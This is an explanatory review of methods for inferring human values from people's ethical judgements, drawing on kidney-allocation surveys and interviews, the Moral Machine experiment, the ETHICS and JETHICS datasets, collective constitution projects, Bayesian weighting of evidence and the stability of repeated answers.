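# Inferring human values from people's ethical judgements: eliciting, weighting and combining the evidence

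## What an ethical judgement can be evidence for

An ethical judgement is a person's answer to a question about what is right, wrong, better or permissible in a described case. Inferring human values from these judgements means working back from people's answers to what they care about. AI researchers took up the method because a system that allocates medical resources or steers a car acts on values whether or not anyone chose them, and human values seem too complex to write down as simple rules. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which calls for experiments on people as part of AI research, describes the simplest version of the plan, in which researchers ask people many questions about what they want, train a model on the answers, and build an AI system that does well according to that model.

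Nobody can observe a person's values. A researcher observes an answer, which depends on the person's values, how the person understood the case, and noise, meaning anything that could change the answer from one day to the next. The researcher therefore has to infer the values from the answer, and that inference can be wrong.

### Two patients and one kidney

Kidney allocation makes a good test case, because there are more patients than kidneys and someone has to decide between them. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which of the two should receive the only available kidney. One of their pairs looked like this:

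| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours able to work afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | underweight | obese |

About 53% of the answers favoured Patient A and 47% favoured Patient B.

The percentages don't show why people chose as they did. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, put a close variant of this pair to 20 members of the American public and asked them to explain their choices. Twelve chose Patient A. One of them thought the pros and cons cancelled out and went by time on the waiting list. Another imagined the dependent as a child and chose A because, after ten more years, the patient would leave behind a young adult instead. These two people gave the same answer for different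 reasons, and one of them relied on an imagined detail. A participant who chose Patient B called the decision really difficult and decided based on years of life.

Even a single reason can reflect several values. Most participants in these interviews thought that waiting time mattered, but some took it as a sign of how urgently a patient needed the kidney, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and some as a matter of fairness to whoever had queued longest. In the pair above, all three readings favour A. They favour different patients when one joined the list yesterday and has a year to live, while the other has waited ten years and is in better health. One participant raised this case and put the sicker newcomer first, but someone who cares about the queue for its own sake might choose the patient who has waited longer.

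People care about far more outcomes than they ever get to show an attitude towards, so an AI system has to predict how they value the rest from a small sample. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalisation problem. A record of past answers doesn't help with a new case unless one knows what produced them, which is why researchers want to infer the underlying value.

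### Judgement, preference, value and principle

A judgement is different from a preference, though ordinary speech often confuses them. "Patient A should get the kidney" is a judgement, while a preference is about which outcome a person wants. The two can conflict. For example, a nurse whose brother is Patient B may want him to get the kidney while judging that it should go to Patient A. Boerstler and colleagues therefore asked participants who *should* get the kidney instead of whom they would give it to.

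A value is a consideration, together with its weight relative to others, that explains a person's judgements across many cases. For example, someone might count a long wait in a patient's favour, and give it more weight than having a dependent. A principle is a general statement from which someone could work out a verdict, such as "give the kidney to whoever has waited longer, unless the other patient would gain at least ten more years of life". People can have values without being able to state them as principles. Most of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of giving each feature a weight, but they could say only which features weighed more, not how much.

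The literature does not consistently distinguish values from preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises work on AI alignment for rarely addressing the difference. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, counts as a value any factor that leads to preferences or helps a group coordinate its decisions, and de Font-Reaulx lets readers substitute "desire" or "preference" for "value". This looseness does some harm, because each step from one to the next loses information. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a person who marks one of two chatbot responses as better could have any of several unrelated or even conflicting reasons, so the choice does not show which principle is behind it.

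Values also depend on one another. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a woman gets a flu shot only because she values not having the flu. An observer who thinks she values vaccination for its own sake has misunderstood her and will predict her badly, since the vaccine would be worth almost nothing to her if she turned out to be immune already. Similarly, one participant in the kidney interviews had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not matter, but then felt drawn to considering them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A model that treated work as something this participant valued for its own sake would favour a patient who worked long hours in misery.

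### Evidence of what?

Suppose a woman says that Patient A should get the kidney. Her answer could be evidence that A really should get it. It could also be evidence of her own considered values, or of the values of a group she belongs to. Whether her answer counts as a mistake depends on which of these the researcher is trying to infer.

If the target is moral truth and people split 53 to 47 over which of two patients has the stronger claim, at least 47% of the answers are wrong. If the claims are exactly equal, everyone who thought one was stronger is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths of this kind. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, thinks the dispute matters less in practice than it seems to, because an AI system would have to follow some set of beliefs about value rather than value itself. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*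 also sets aside what is objectively good, as not yet available as a target for training. I think the practical obstacle is that using a respondent's answer as evidence of moral truth requires some reason to believe that people like that respondent tend to get such questions right, and researchers have no answer key to check them against.

If the aim is to infer each person's own considered values, two people who disagree can both be right. A considered judgement is one that a person makes calmly and with some confidence, knowing the relevant facts and having no personal stake (the philosopher John Rawls proposed tests for this in 1951). An error is then an answer that the person would withdraw under those conditions. Four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while talking it through, two of them about dependents, when the interviewer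 asked for their reasons. False beliefs also cause such errors. De Font-Reaulx imagines a smoker who values smoking only because he thinks it harmless, and asks whether an AI system should serve the wish he has or the one he would have if he knew that smoking was harmful.

This target is difficult to use because somebody has to decide which corrections to make. Gabriel observes that once researchers filter people's actual preferences for information and rationality, they are no longer just reporting what they found. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests extensive corrections. Its target is the answer a person would give with their biases pointed out to them, all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. The paper calls this reflective equilibrium, a term philosophers use for the state in which someone's case judgements and general principles fit together after both have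 been adjusted. It also concedes that the idea may not be well defined for real people.

If the aim is to learn a group's values, the 53–47 split is itself the finding. People in the minority are not mistaken in sincerely disagreeing. The errors to worry about are the researcher's, such as surveying an unrepresentative sample or reporting that "the public favours Patient A" when the public is divided. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns of a related failure in language models, where one moderate answer can conceal several clusters of people with incompatible values.

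Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, works out what follows for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid annotators compare a model's responses and developers train the model towards the ones the annotators prefer. If annotators supply evidence about facts, agreement between them is a good sign and a yes-or-no summary may be enough. Developers should record the proportion of annotators giving each answer if the evidence is about a community's views, where there is no reason to expect agreement.

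Coyne also describes two uses of human answers in which they are not independent evidence of anything. In one, annotators stand in for the designers, so an answer is wrong if it differs from what the designers think. OpenAI's researchers said of their InstructGPT project that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the other, a representative group has the authority to decide what the system will do, somewhat as a legislature does, but its vote doesn't show that the decision is correct. Projects often don't make clear to annotators which of these roles they have. If annotators are told only to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may apply company policy, another her own conscience and a third her sense of what most people think. The pooled answers are then evidence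 of a mixture that nobody intended to measure.

### Asking people and watching them

One could infer values from people's behaviour instead of asking them questions, as economists do with revealed preferences. Gabriel gives several reasons to hesitate. Many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour optimal, and choosing among them requires contestable assumptions about how rational people are. Behaviour is informative only about choices that people actually face, which leaves out emergencies. It also leaves out decisions such as how to allocate kidneys, which hardly anyone has had to make. People also choose things that harm them, hold preferences about how others should live, and learn to want less when they have had little.

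An ethical judgement is about what people ought to do, which can differ from what they actually do. A person who jumps a queue may firmly believe that queue-jumping is wrong. Her behaviour is poor evidence of that belief, but asking her what people ought to do elicits it directly. In a laboratory trust game, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that a researcher could learn a community's standard by asking earlier players how much the second player *should* return, but not by asking how much most players *do* return.

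Asking people what ought to be done elicits judgements about ethics, but those judgements can still be false. Gabriel objects to learning ethics from behaviour because people could be mistaken, and he applies the same objection to what they already believe.

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-AI Complementarity* that human input is indispensable because people are, by definition, the source of information about human values. They reason that a value is a human value only if humans hold it, and that an AI system's action is not in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions for judging. They distinguish this from the claim that people report their values well, which they accept is often untrue under time pressure or when questions are badly designed.

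A commenter called Charlie, replying to the post by Bridgers and colleagues, accepted their definition but disputed the conclusions they drew from it. Bridgers and colleagues hoped to improve human answers through deliberation, expert judgement and help from AI. Charlie thought people were too inconsistent for that, even in neutral settings, and asked what "accuracy" could mean when someone's conclusions depend on what they have read or how an argument is framed. Charlie also suggested that snap judgements might themselves be part of what people value, proposed learning a notion of values that is robust to inconsistency, and added that a good enough AI system could predict what a human committee would say without convening it. Bridgers and colleagues replied that checking those predictions would still take human input. Their argument is the stronger one, but it establishes only a limited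 point. The definition makes human endorsement the standard for human values, but it does not establish how closely any particular answer matches what the person would endorse.

A person's ethical judgement may not reveal a stable preference. Boerstler and colleagues give the example of a doctor who puts equity before efficiency one day and says the opposite the next, though nothing relevant has changed. Nobody could tell which policy the doctor really prefers, if either, and most surveys of moral preferences would miss the problem because they ask each question only once. Several people in the kidney interviews wanted more information about the patients before answering, and people who fill such gaps with guesses may guess differently next time. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares language models' choices with people's, acknowledges that its dilemmas also leave out clinical compatibility,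 logistics and regulation, so they bear on value judgements and not on how a system would perform in a hospital.

### How far one answer should move an estimate

Weak evidence is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength a number. In its odds form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of a rival. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

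Suppose that waiting time either matters a lot to the woman who chose Patient A or hardly matters to her. Before she answers, the two seem equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. If waiting time matters a lot, she will choose A with probability 0.8, since she may still be swayed by B's extra ten years or misread the table. If it hardly matters, she will choose A with probability 0.4, since she may care about the dependent. Her choice of A therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, which makes the posterior odds 2 to 1 and raises the probability that waiting time matters a lot to her from a half to two thirds. If she had chosen B, the ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.6, and the odds would have fallen to 1 to 3.

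Noise moves the ratio towards 1, where an answer provides no evidence. If she picks at random half of the time, the two probabilities become 0.65 and 0.45, the ratio drops to about 1.4, and the same answer raises the probability only to 59%. Prior knowledge also matters. De Font-Reaulx describes a man, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies should think the mistake more likely.

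The ratio also depends on what is being inferred. If the question is whether 60% or 40% of the public favours Patient A, one randomly chosen person's vote for A has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, so it takes many such votes to answer it. For moral truth, the ratio depends on how much more often people choose A when A is the right choice than when it isn't. Nobody can measure that, because there is no independent record of the right answers to compare people's choices with.

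Researchers first choose whom to ask, which cases to ask about and how to word the questions. They then repeat questions to see which answers stay the same, and vary the setting to separate morally relevant influences from irrelevant ones. They fit a model to each person's answers, estimate how reliable each source is and how much weight it deserves, and add other evidence, such as behaviour and written principles. Finally, they revise the judgements and principles to fit each other, and check whether the inferred values are right.

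## Choosing whom to ask, which cases to use and how people answer

A hospital that wants people's views on how to allocate kidneys could survey the public or only its own patients. It could ask them about invented patients or written rules, and have them answer with a click or in an hour-long conversation. These choices limit what the answers can be evidence of, and later analysis can rarely remove those limits.

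### Whom to ask

People with different experience disagree about who should get an organ. Keswani and colleagues cite one study in which ethicists, health professionals and lay people preferred significantly different allocation policies, and another in which kidney specialists put patients' health first and wanted policymakers to handle the social questions. One reason to ask patients is that they know what years of dialysis are like, but they also have a personal stake in the rules. Keswani and colleagues interviewed lay people because they wanted to know how the public thinks hospitals ought to decide.

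Collecting more answers does not correct a skewed sample. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports on an online game in which visitors judged what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid killing someone. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Chance hardly affects averages over so many answers, and the standard error on the effect of a victim's age was only 0.0008. But the standard error does not measure bias from who took part, and the players were people who had heard of the game and wanted to play it. Only 492,921 of them filled in the optional survey about themselves. The 130 countries compared had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. A random sample of just 1,000 people estimates a percentage to within about three points, 19 times in 20, without favouring people who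 like online games.

### Stakes, and "should" or "would"

Almost all of this research uses invented cases, because researchers are not allowed to allocate real kidneys as an experiment. Invented cases also let them change one detail at a time. But respondents face no consequences for a careless answer, and Keswani and colleagues accept that people may reason differently outside an experiment. Giving respondents a personal stake in the outcome would create a different problem, because it rules out a considered judgement.

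In the kidney interviews, interviewers tried to make an imaginary decision feel serious by describing dialysis and the harm it does, then asking participants to picture themselves on a hospital committee writing rules for future allocations. When the interviewers later asked how well each of five strategies matched the way participants had decided, many confused their own strategy with the one they would recommend as a policy, possibly because of this setup.

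Wording matters for the same reason. "Whom would you choose?" asks people to predict their own behaviour instead of judging who should get the kidney. Visitors to the Moral Machine clicked on the outcome they found preferable. Some may have chosen what they thought was right and others what they would hope for as a passenger, but the data don't distinguish the two.

### What goes into a case

Awad and colleagues built their scenarios around nine factors. The car could stay on course or swerve, and it could spare people or pets, more lives or fewer, the young or the elderly, men or women, the fit or the less fit, people of higher or lower social status, pedestrians or passengers, and people crossing legally or jaywalkers. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) criticises the standard analysis of such data for assuming that researchers already know which factors matter,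 when that is part of what they want to find out. Searching the data for overlooked combinations of features is hard because even a simple description of the scenarios yields more than 11,000 possible three-way interactions.

Before showing participants a list, the kidney interviewers asked them an open question about which facts about a patient should count and which should not. Unprompted, almost everyone brought up age, and almost everyone said that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. The interviewers then built each participant's first pair of patients from two features that the participant had called relevant. One feature favoured Patient A, the other favoured Patient B, and everything else was equal.

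Answers are easier to interpret when the cases differ only slightly. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had people write closely matched versions of scenarios. In one version, Eric sees a man running towards a lift and holds the door with his foot. In the other, he presses the button that closes it. If people judge Eric differently in the two versions, the reason must be what he did with the door.

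Short cases leave out most of what people know about one another in real life. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, therefore based 156 dilemmas on film plots, which include motives, relationships and consequences. But richer cases are harder to learn from, because when two film plots get different verdicts, many details could explain the difference.

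### Choosing between two options

The Moral Machine is the best-known example of the pairwise choice, in which a person picks one of two options. Each session showed 13 crashes. In one, the car's brakes fail, and it can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. The visitor clicks on one outcome and moves on. Nobody has to state a principle or put a number on a life, which helps explain how the game collected so many answers.

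Awad and colleagues measured the effect of each attribute as the difference between the probability that visitors spared characters who had it and the probability that they spared characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. For the young against the elderly, the difference was 0.49, so about three choices in four favoured the young. Visitors also strongly favoured people over animals and more lives over fewer, but only weakly favoured women over men and pedestrians over passengers.

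The result on age conflicts with a rule that a German government commission on automated driving proposed in 2017, which prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues thought policymakers who refuse to give children special status would have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They did not conclude that the commission should change its rule.

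These data describe crowds much better than they describe individuals. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used an early version of the dataset, with 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each. The scenarios had 23 features, and 14 binary choices cannot determine how much weight one person gives to each feature.

Later researchers gave the same scenarios to AI systems. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) compared language models' choices with people's, and *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) still used the original nine comparisons. Any gap in the 2018 design therefore carries over into those tests. If no scenario includes a consideration, the tests can't show whether a model weighs it as people do.

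### Keeping only the labels that people agree on

Researchers can look for questions on which people agree, instead of measuring how they disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues did this to build ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing how well language models predict common moral judgements. It covers justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Crowdworkers wrote most of the scenarios, and other crowdworkers relabelled them. For justice, duties and short everyday cases, the researchers kept an example if at least four of five people agreed. They took longer cases from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% of them on one side. They also excluded mercy killing and capital punishment from the short everyday cases to avoid ambiguous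 dilemmas.

This gives researchers an answer key that they can score a model against in seconds. It also excludes cases in which values conflict, such as the choice between two kidney patients, so even a perfect score would not show how a model would make a hard decision. Hendrycks and colleagues kept about 1,000 contentious Reddit cases as a separate test of whether models could tell that people disagreed about them. The best model of 2020 scored 69% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

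Small panels also let some contested cases through. Suppose a question divides the public 53 to 47, like the kidney pair in the previous section. If five people chosen at random from that public answer it, four or more of them will agree about 38% of the time, and the label will then depend on which five happened to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues reduced this risk by asking crowdworkers to write clear-cut cases, but filtering by agreement in a small panel would work much less well on cases that weren't chosen for their clarity.

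Agreement in one country does not guarantee agreement in another. The original contributors were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When ten people in India relabelled each short everyday case, their majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) used the same method to collect about 78,000 examples in Japanese for *JETHICS*. Some of the labels depend on local custom. For example, the label for singing a children's cartoon theme at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony is "unacceptable", which OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong.

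In the Japanese project, agreement also depended heavily on the question. Takeshita and Rzepka measured it with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.74 for everyday morality but only 0.18 for which of two situations brings more well-being. They think agreement on well-being was low because raters relied on their own idea of it. Hendrycks and colleagues had instead asked people to rank situations as a typical American would, which makes agreement more likely but yields evidence about what people believe others like. Takeshita and Rzepka argue that the low figure is not a problem because they excluded examples with significant disagreement. That seems too optimistic, because if three or four raters agree little more than chance would produce, much of the agreement in the remaining examples is luck. Takeshita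 and Rzepka do warn that a few people's agreement does not make an action morally right.

### Voting on written principles

People can judge general statements instead of cases. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, meaning a list of principles to train it on. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, and Anthropic trained a model on it. This model showed less social bias than one trained on a constitution that Anthropic's staff had written, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

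A vote on a principle covers many cases at once, and people can read the resulting list and object to it. But it gives little evidence about trade-offs. Someone can agree that a chatbot should be honest and that it should be kind without saying what it should do when the truth is unkind. Statements that rank one value above another tend to get too little support. In the Polis vote, one statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither won enough agreement to enter the constitution. The model's developers still have to settle such conflicts without guidance from the vote.

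In *Collective Alignment* (2025), OpenAI tried to connect principles to examples by asking over 1,000 people from several countries to rank alternative responses to contested requests and explain their rankings. It compared these rankings with those implied by its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI found broad agreement and revised some passages where the two differed. Concrete responses are easier to judge than abstract principles, but participants did not vote on the Model Spec's wording. OpenAI's staff had to infer which principle lay behind a disagreement, and they decided which changes to adopt. Other researchers ask people directly for the considerations behind their answers, record these on "value cards", and link the cards into a "moral graph".

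### Asking people to explain themselves

The kidney interviews produced only 60 choices, three from each of 20 people, and each participant received at least $20. But Keswani and colleagues also heard people explain how they reached their answers. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise did not treat every extra unit of a feature the same. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One of them explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

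A few choices would not reveal such rules. Suppose one person counts a patient's dependents and another only considers whether there are any. Both prefer a patient with one dependent to a patient with none, but their answers differ when one patient has one dependent and the other has four. Researchers whose survey never includes this second pair would conclude that the two people have the same values.

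People also changed their rules from one pair of patients to the next. One participant ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it looked small beside a five-year difference in life expectancy. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other ways. On difficult pairs, some people decided by the one feature that mattered most to them, while others gave each patient points and added them up. Six participants said they were unsure of their judgements, but a survey would have recorded only their choice of A or B.

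Explanations can mislead too. Keswani and colleagues could not check whether the reasons people gave were their real ones, and three pairs are too few to see whether someone follows a rule consistently. An interview may also change the opinions it is supposed to record, as the changes of mind about dependents suggest. That could help someone who wants considered judgements, as long as the interviewer doesn't steer people towards a particular conclusion. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining surveys with shorter discussions, which would be cheaper than full interviews and still reveal some of the reasoning.

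### When "I cannot decide" is not an option

Most surveys that use pairwise choices force people to pick a side, so a split of 53 to 47 can mean very different things. Among 100 people, 53 might be sure that Patient A should get the kidney and 47 equally sure about Patient B. Or 13 might be sure about A and 7 about B, while the other 80 can't decide and split evenly. In the first group, any decision will seem wrong to about half the people. In the second, most people might happily accept a lottery.

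Forced choices can make preferences look stronger or more widespread than they are. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* points out that when researchers added neutral options to similar dilemmas, a significant proportion of people chose them, so the Moral Machine may overestimate some preferences.

Choi and colleagues tested the effect of offering people better options instead of neutral ones. They wrote or collected two extra courses of action for each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side. The other reframed the problem, for example by involving someone whom the original description had left out. Five people judged each dilemma, and about 60% of the 1,535 answers were for one of the additions. Where people had written the additions, participants chose the compromise 34.8% of the time and the reframed option 25.6%. They rarely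 chose either in a group of dilemmas about safety and security. Choi and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on war dilemmas in which 71% of 1,745 participants chose a compromise at least once. Many people who pick A or B in a two-option survey may therefore think that both are bad answers.

A compromise is still a decision, and a kidney can't be divided between two patients. A person who says "I cannot decide" may think that the patients have equal claims, or may have no way to compare a child's need with ten years of life. Others may want more information about the patients, or refuse on principle to rank human lives. An AI system should respond differently to each of these reasons, so a survey that lets people say they cannot decide should also ask why. Some people will use this option to avoid thinking, but forcing them to choose would be no more informative. Language models are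 a further problem, because *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that they rarely express indecision even when they can.

Researchers can also look for the point of indecision directly. Keswani and colleagues suggest leaving one number blank and asking the participant to fill it in so that the two patients have equal claims. For example, if Patient A has waited five years and Patient B three, how many more years of life would B have to gain? A single answer shows how the person trades waiting time against years of life, which would otherwise take many choices to work out. However, the two methods may give different results. In studies of economic preferences, people who fill in a blank often make different trade-offs from people who choose between complete options.

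### Fixed, random and active selection of cases

People get tired, so researchers have to choose their questions carefully. The simplest approach is to show everyone the same cases. Keswani and colleagues gave all 20 participants the same second and third pairs of kidney patients, so they could count how many people favoured each patient. Fixed cases also let researchers repeat a question later to see whether the answer changes. But they don't show how people would judge combinations of features that the researcher left out.

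Random selection covers a wider range of cases. The Moral Machine randomized many features of its scenarios so that, on average, a preference for the young would not be confused with a preference for, say, pedestrians. But many random questions are wasted. If every feature that a person cares about favours the same patient, we can predict their answer without asking.

Active learning tries to avoid this waste by using a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. The usual guide is information, measured in bits. If a researcher can already predict with probability *p* that someone will choose Patient A, the answer carries at most

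H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

| Probability of the more likely answer | Most that the answer can tell, in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |

On this measure, one question with an even chance of either answer can be worth a dozen whose answers are 99% predictable.

These figures are upper limits, since an answer may be hard to predict only because the person is inconsistent. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues departed from their own most frequent answer 10–18% of the time on certain repeated pairs. If a researcher has no idea which patient someone usually favours, one answer from a perfectly consistent person provides 1 bit about the usual choice. That falls to 0.53 bits if the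 person gives the opposite answer 10% of the time, and to 0.32 bits at 18%.

Keswani and colleagues compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. One method estimates the boundary between pairs where a person would choose option A and pairs where they would choose option B, then asks about the pair closest to it. The other, a Bayesian method, picks the pair whose answer should best distinguish between many possible accounts of the person's preferences. The researchers tested both on simulated people, whose true preferences they knew. Most of these people scored each option by adding up weighted features. The simulated people answered up to 50 questions about cases with 3 to 15 features, and the researchers checked how well the inferred weights predicted 1,000 other choices.

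Active learning did better than selecting questions at random as long as preferences stayed the same. The researchers then made the simulated people change their preferences partway through, as real people might while learning about an unfamiliar problem. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered well. When a simulated person switched after ten questions to using only their most important feature, the method overtook random selection again within about ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit preferences the person no longer had.

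Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the researchers made wrong assumptions about how people decide. They simulated people who followed if-then rules, let one feature change the importance of another, or used facts that the survey left out. The further these people departed from simple weighted addition, the less active learning helped. This is a serious problem for moral judgements, since people in the later kidney interviews did all of these things.

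The Bayesian method outperformed random questions even when people made large random errors in comparing the patients, as long as their weights were stable. Active learning had almost no advantage when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next.

Answers about the closest cases are also the least stable. A small random error can reverse someone's choice when two patients seem almost equal, but not when one has a much stronger claim. Boerstler and colleagues likewise found that people answered less consistently on pairs they found difficult. In the simulations with random errors, the method that asks about the pair nearest the boundary lost its advantage as the errors grew. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to early answers if preferences take time to settle, but this requires knowing in advance that they will.

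Simulated people can't show how often real people have these problems. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes a way to test active learning on people, using decisions about which COVID-19 patients to treat first. Each participant answers both random questions and questions an algorithm chose, so differences between participants can't explain why one method does better. Researchers don't know real people's true weights, so they can only check which method better predicts a person's other answers, and those answers may change from day to day.

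## Repeating questions to see whether answers hold

Researchers have to ask a person the same questions again to find out whether their answers are stable. People who recognise a case may just repeat what they remember saying, so the repeated questions have to be hard to spot.

### Hiding the repeats

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, hid repeated cases in a survey about kidney patients. They invited people to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and showed them 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, so a person who attended all five judged each of these pairs ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left every time. Shuffling makes a pair harder to recognise. It also makes a participant who always clicks on the left look inconsistent instead of perfectly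 stable.

People who don't read the questions will also look inconsistent, so each session included two attention checks, in which one patient was certain to reject the kidney and would gain no years of life from it. Keswani and colleagues discarded any session in which a participant failed either check. This left 1,227 of the 1,410 participants, and the results cover only the 404 of them who had completed at least three sessions. People who keep coming back are probably more careful than people who drop out, so the public may be less consistent than the study suggests.

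The six repeated pairs ranged from easy to hard. These are two of them:

| | Easier pair, Patient A | Easier pair, Patient B | Harder pair, Patient A | Harder pair, Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly hours able to work afterwards | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
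| Past serious crimes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | morbidly obese | normal | normal | underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

In the easier pair, only the years of life gained favour Patient A, and the other seven features favour B. In the harder pair, each patient has four features in their favour.

A person's response stability on a repeated pair is the share of times they gave their most frequent answer. If someone chooses Patient B nine times out of ten, their stability on that pair is 0.9.

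### What a stability of 86% means

Boerstler and colleagues had already used repeated pairs in two smaller kidney studies, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the second study, stability averaged about 99% on uncontroversial pairs and about 86% on controversial ones. Random clicking can't explain the gap, because it would have lowered stability on the uncontroversial pairs too. Instability was also associated with longer response times, which is evidence against skimming, because people who skim answer quickly. Without the response times, skimming might have explained the gap, since a glance is enough when one patient has a much stronger claim.

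A stability of 86% sounds high. But if someone gives their usual answer with probability 0.86 each time, the probability that two of their answers agree is

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76.

So if a survey asked people one of these questions twice, about one person in four would change their answer. This assumes that everyone is equally stable. If half the participants never changed their answers and the other half had a stability of 0.72, the average would still be 0.86, but about one person in five would change their answer. This mixture is probably closer to the truth, because Boerstler and colleagues found large differences between people.

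It is also easy to compare 0.86 with the wrong baseline. Someone who flips a coin has no preference at all, so one might expect them to score 0.5. They would score that only if their answers split exactly evenly, and ten coin flips come out five–five only about a quarter of the time. Any other result gives them a "most frequent answer" that they never really favoured. Over an even number *n* of presentations, a coin-flipper's average stability is

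1/2 + C(*n*, *n*/2) / 2^(*n*+1),

where C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the *n* presentations.

| Times a person sees the pair | Average stability from coin flips |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.62 |

A stability of 0.86 is about 63% of the way from 0.62 to perfect consistency, whereas it would be 72% of the way from 0.5. The table also shows why researchers shouldn't compare the raw scores of people who saw a pair different numbers of times. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, someone who attended three sessions saw each repeated pair six times, and would look slightly more stable by luck alone than someone who attended all five.

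Even ten repeats provide little evidence about one person's preference on one pair. Someone who answers by flipping a coin gives the same answer at least seven times out of ten about 34% of the time, so a score of 0.7 could easily come from someone with no preference. A score of 0.9 or more is much better evidence of a preference, because coin flips produce it only about 2% of the time.

Unstable answers distort estimates of a whole population's views less than estimates of one person's. Suppose 60% of people usually favour Patient A, 40% usually favour Patient B, and everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time. A survey that asks each person once will find a split of about 57 to 43, which understates the majority but doesn't reverse it. An AI system that acts for one person based on a single answer has a 14% chance of choosing the patient that person usually doesn't favour.

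### Which judgements change

In the larger kidney study, people departed from their most frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the pairs with the fewest trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also estimated how difficult each pair was for each participant. They used the person's other answers to estimate how much weight each feature had, calculated a total score for each patient, and counted a pair as difficult if the two scores were close. People's answers were less stable on pairs that were difficult for them. Answers were also less stable among people who relied on many features, and slightly less stable where people took longer to answer.

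Noise alone would make difficult pairs less stable, even for someone whose weights never change, because small random errors reverse close decisions much more often than easy ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that instability is not just random noise, since it is related to how people make their decisions, but this doesn't follow. Their results do rule out noise that affects every case equally.

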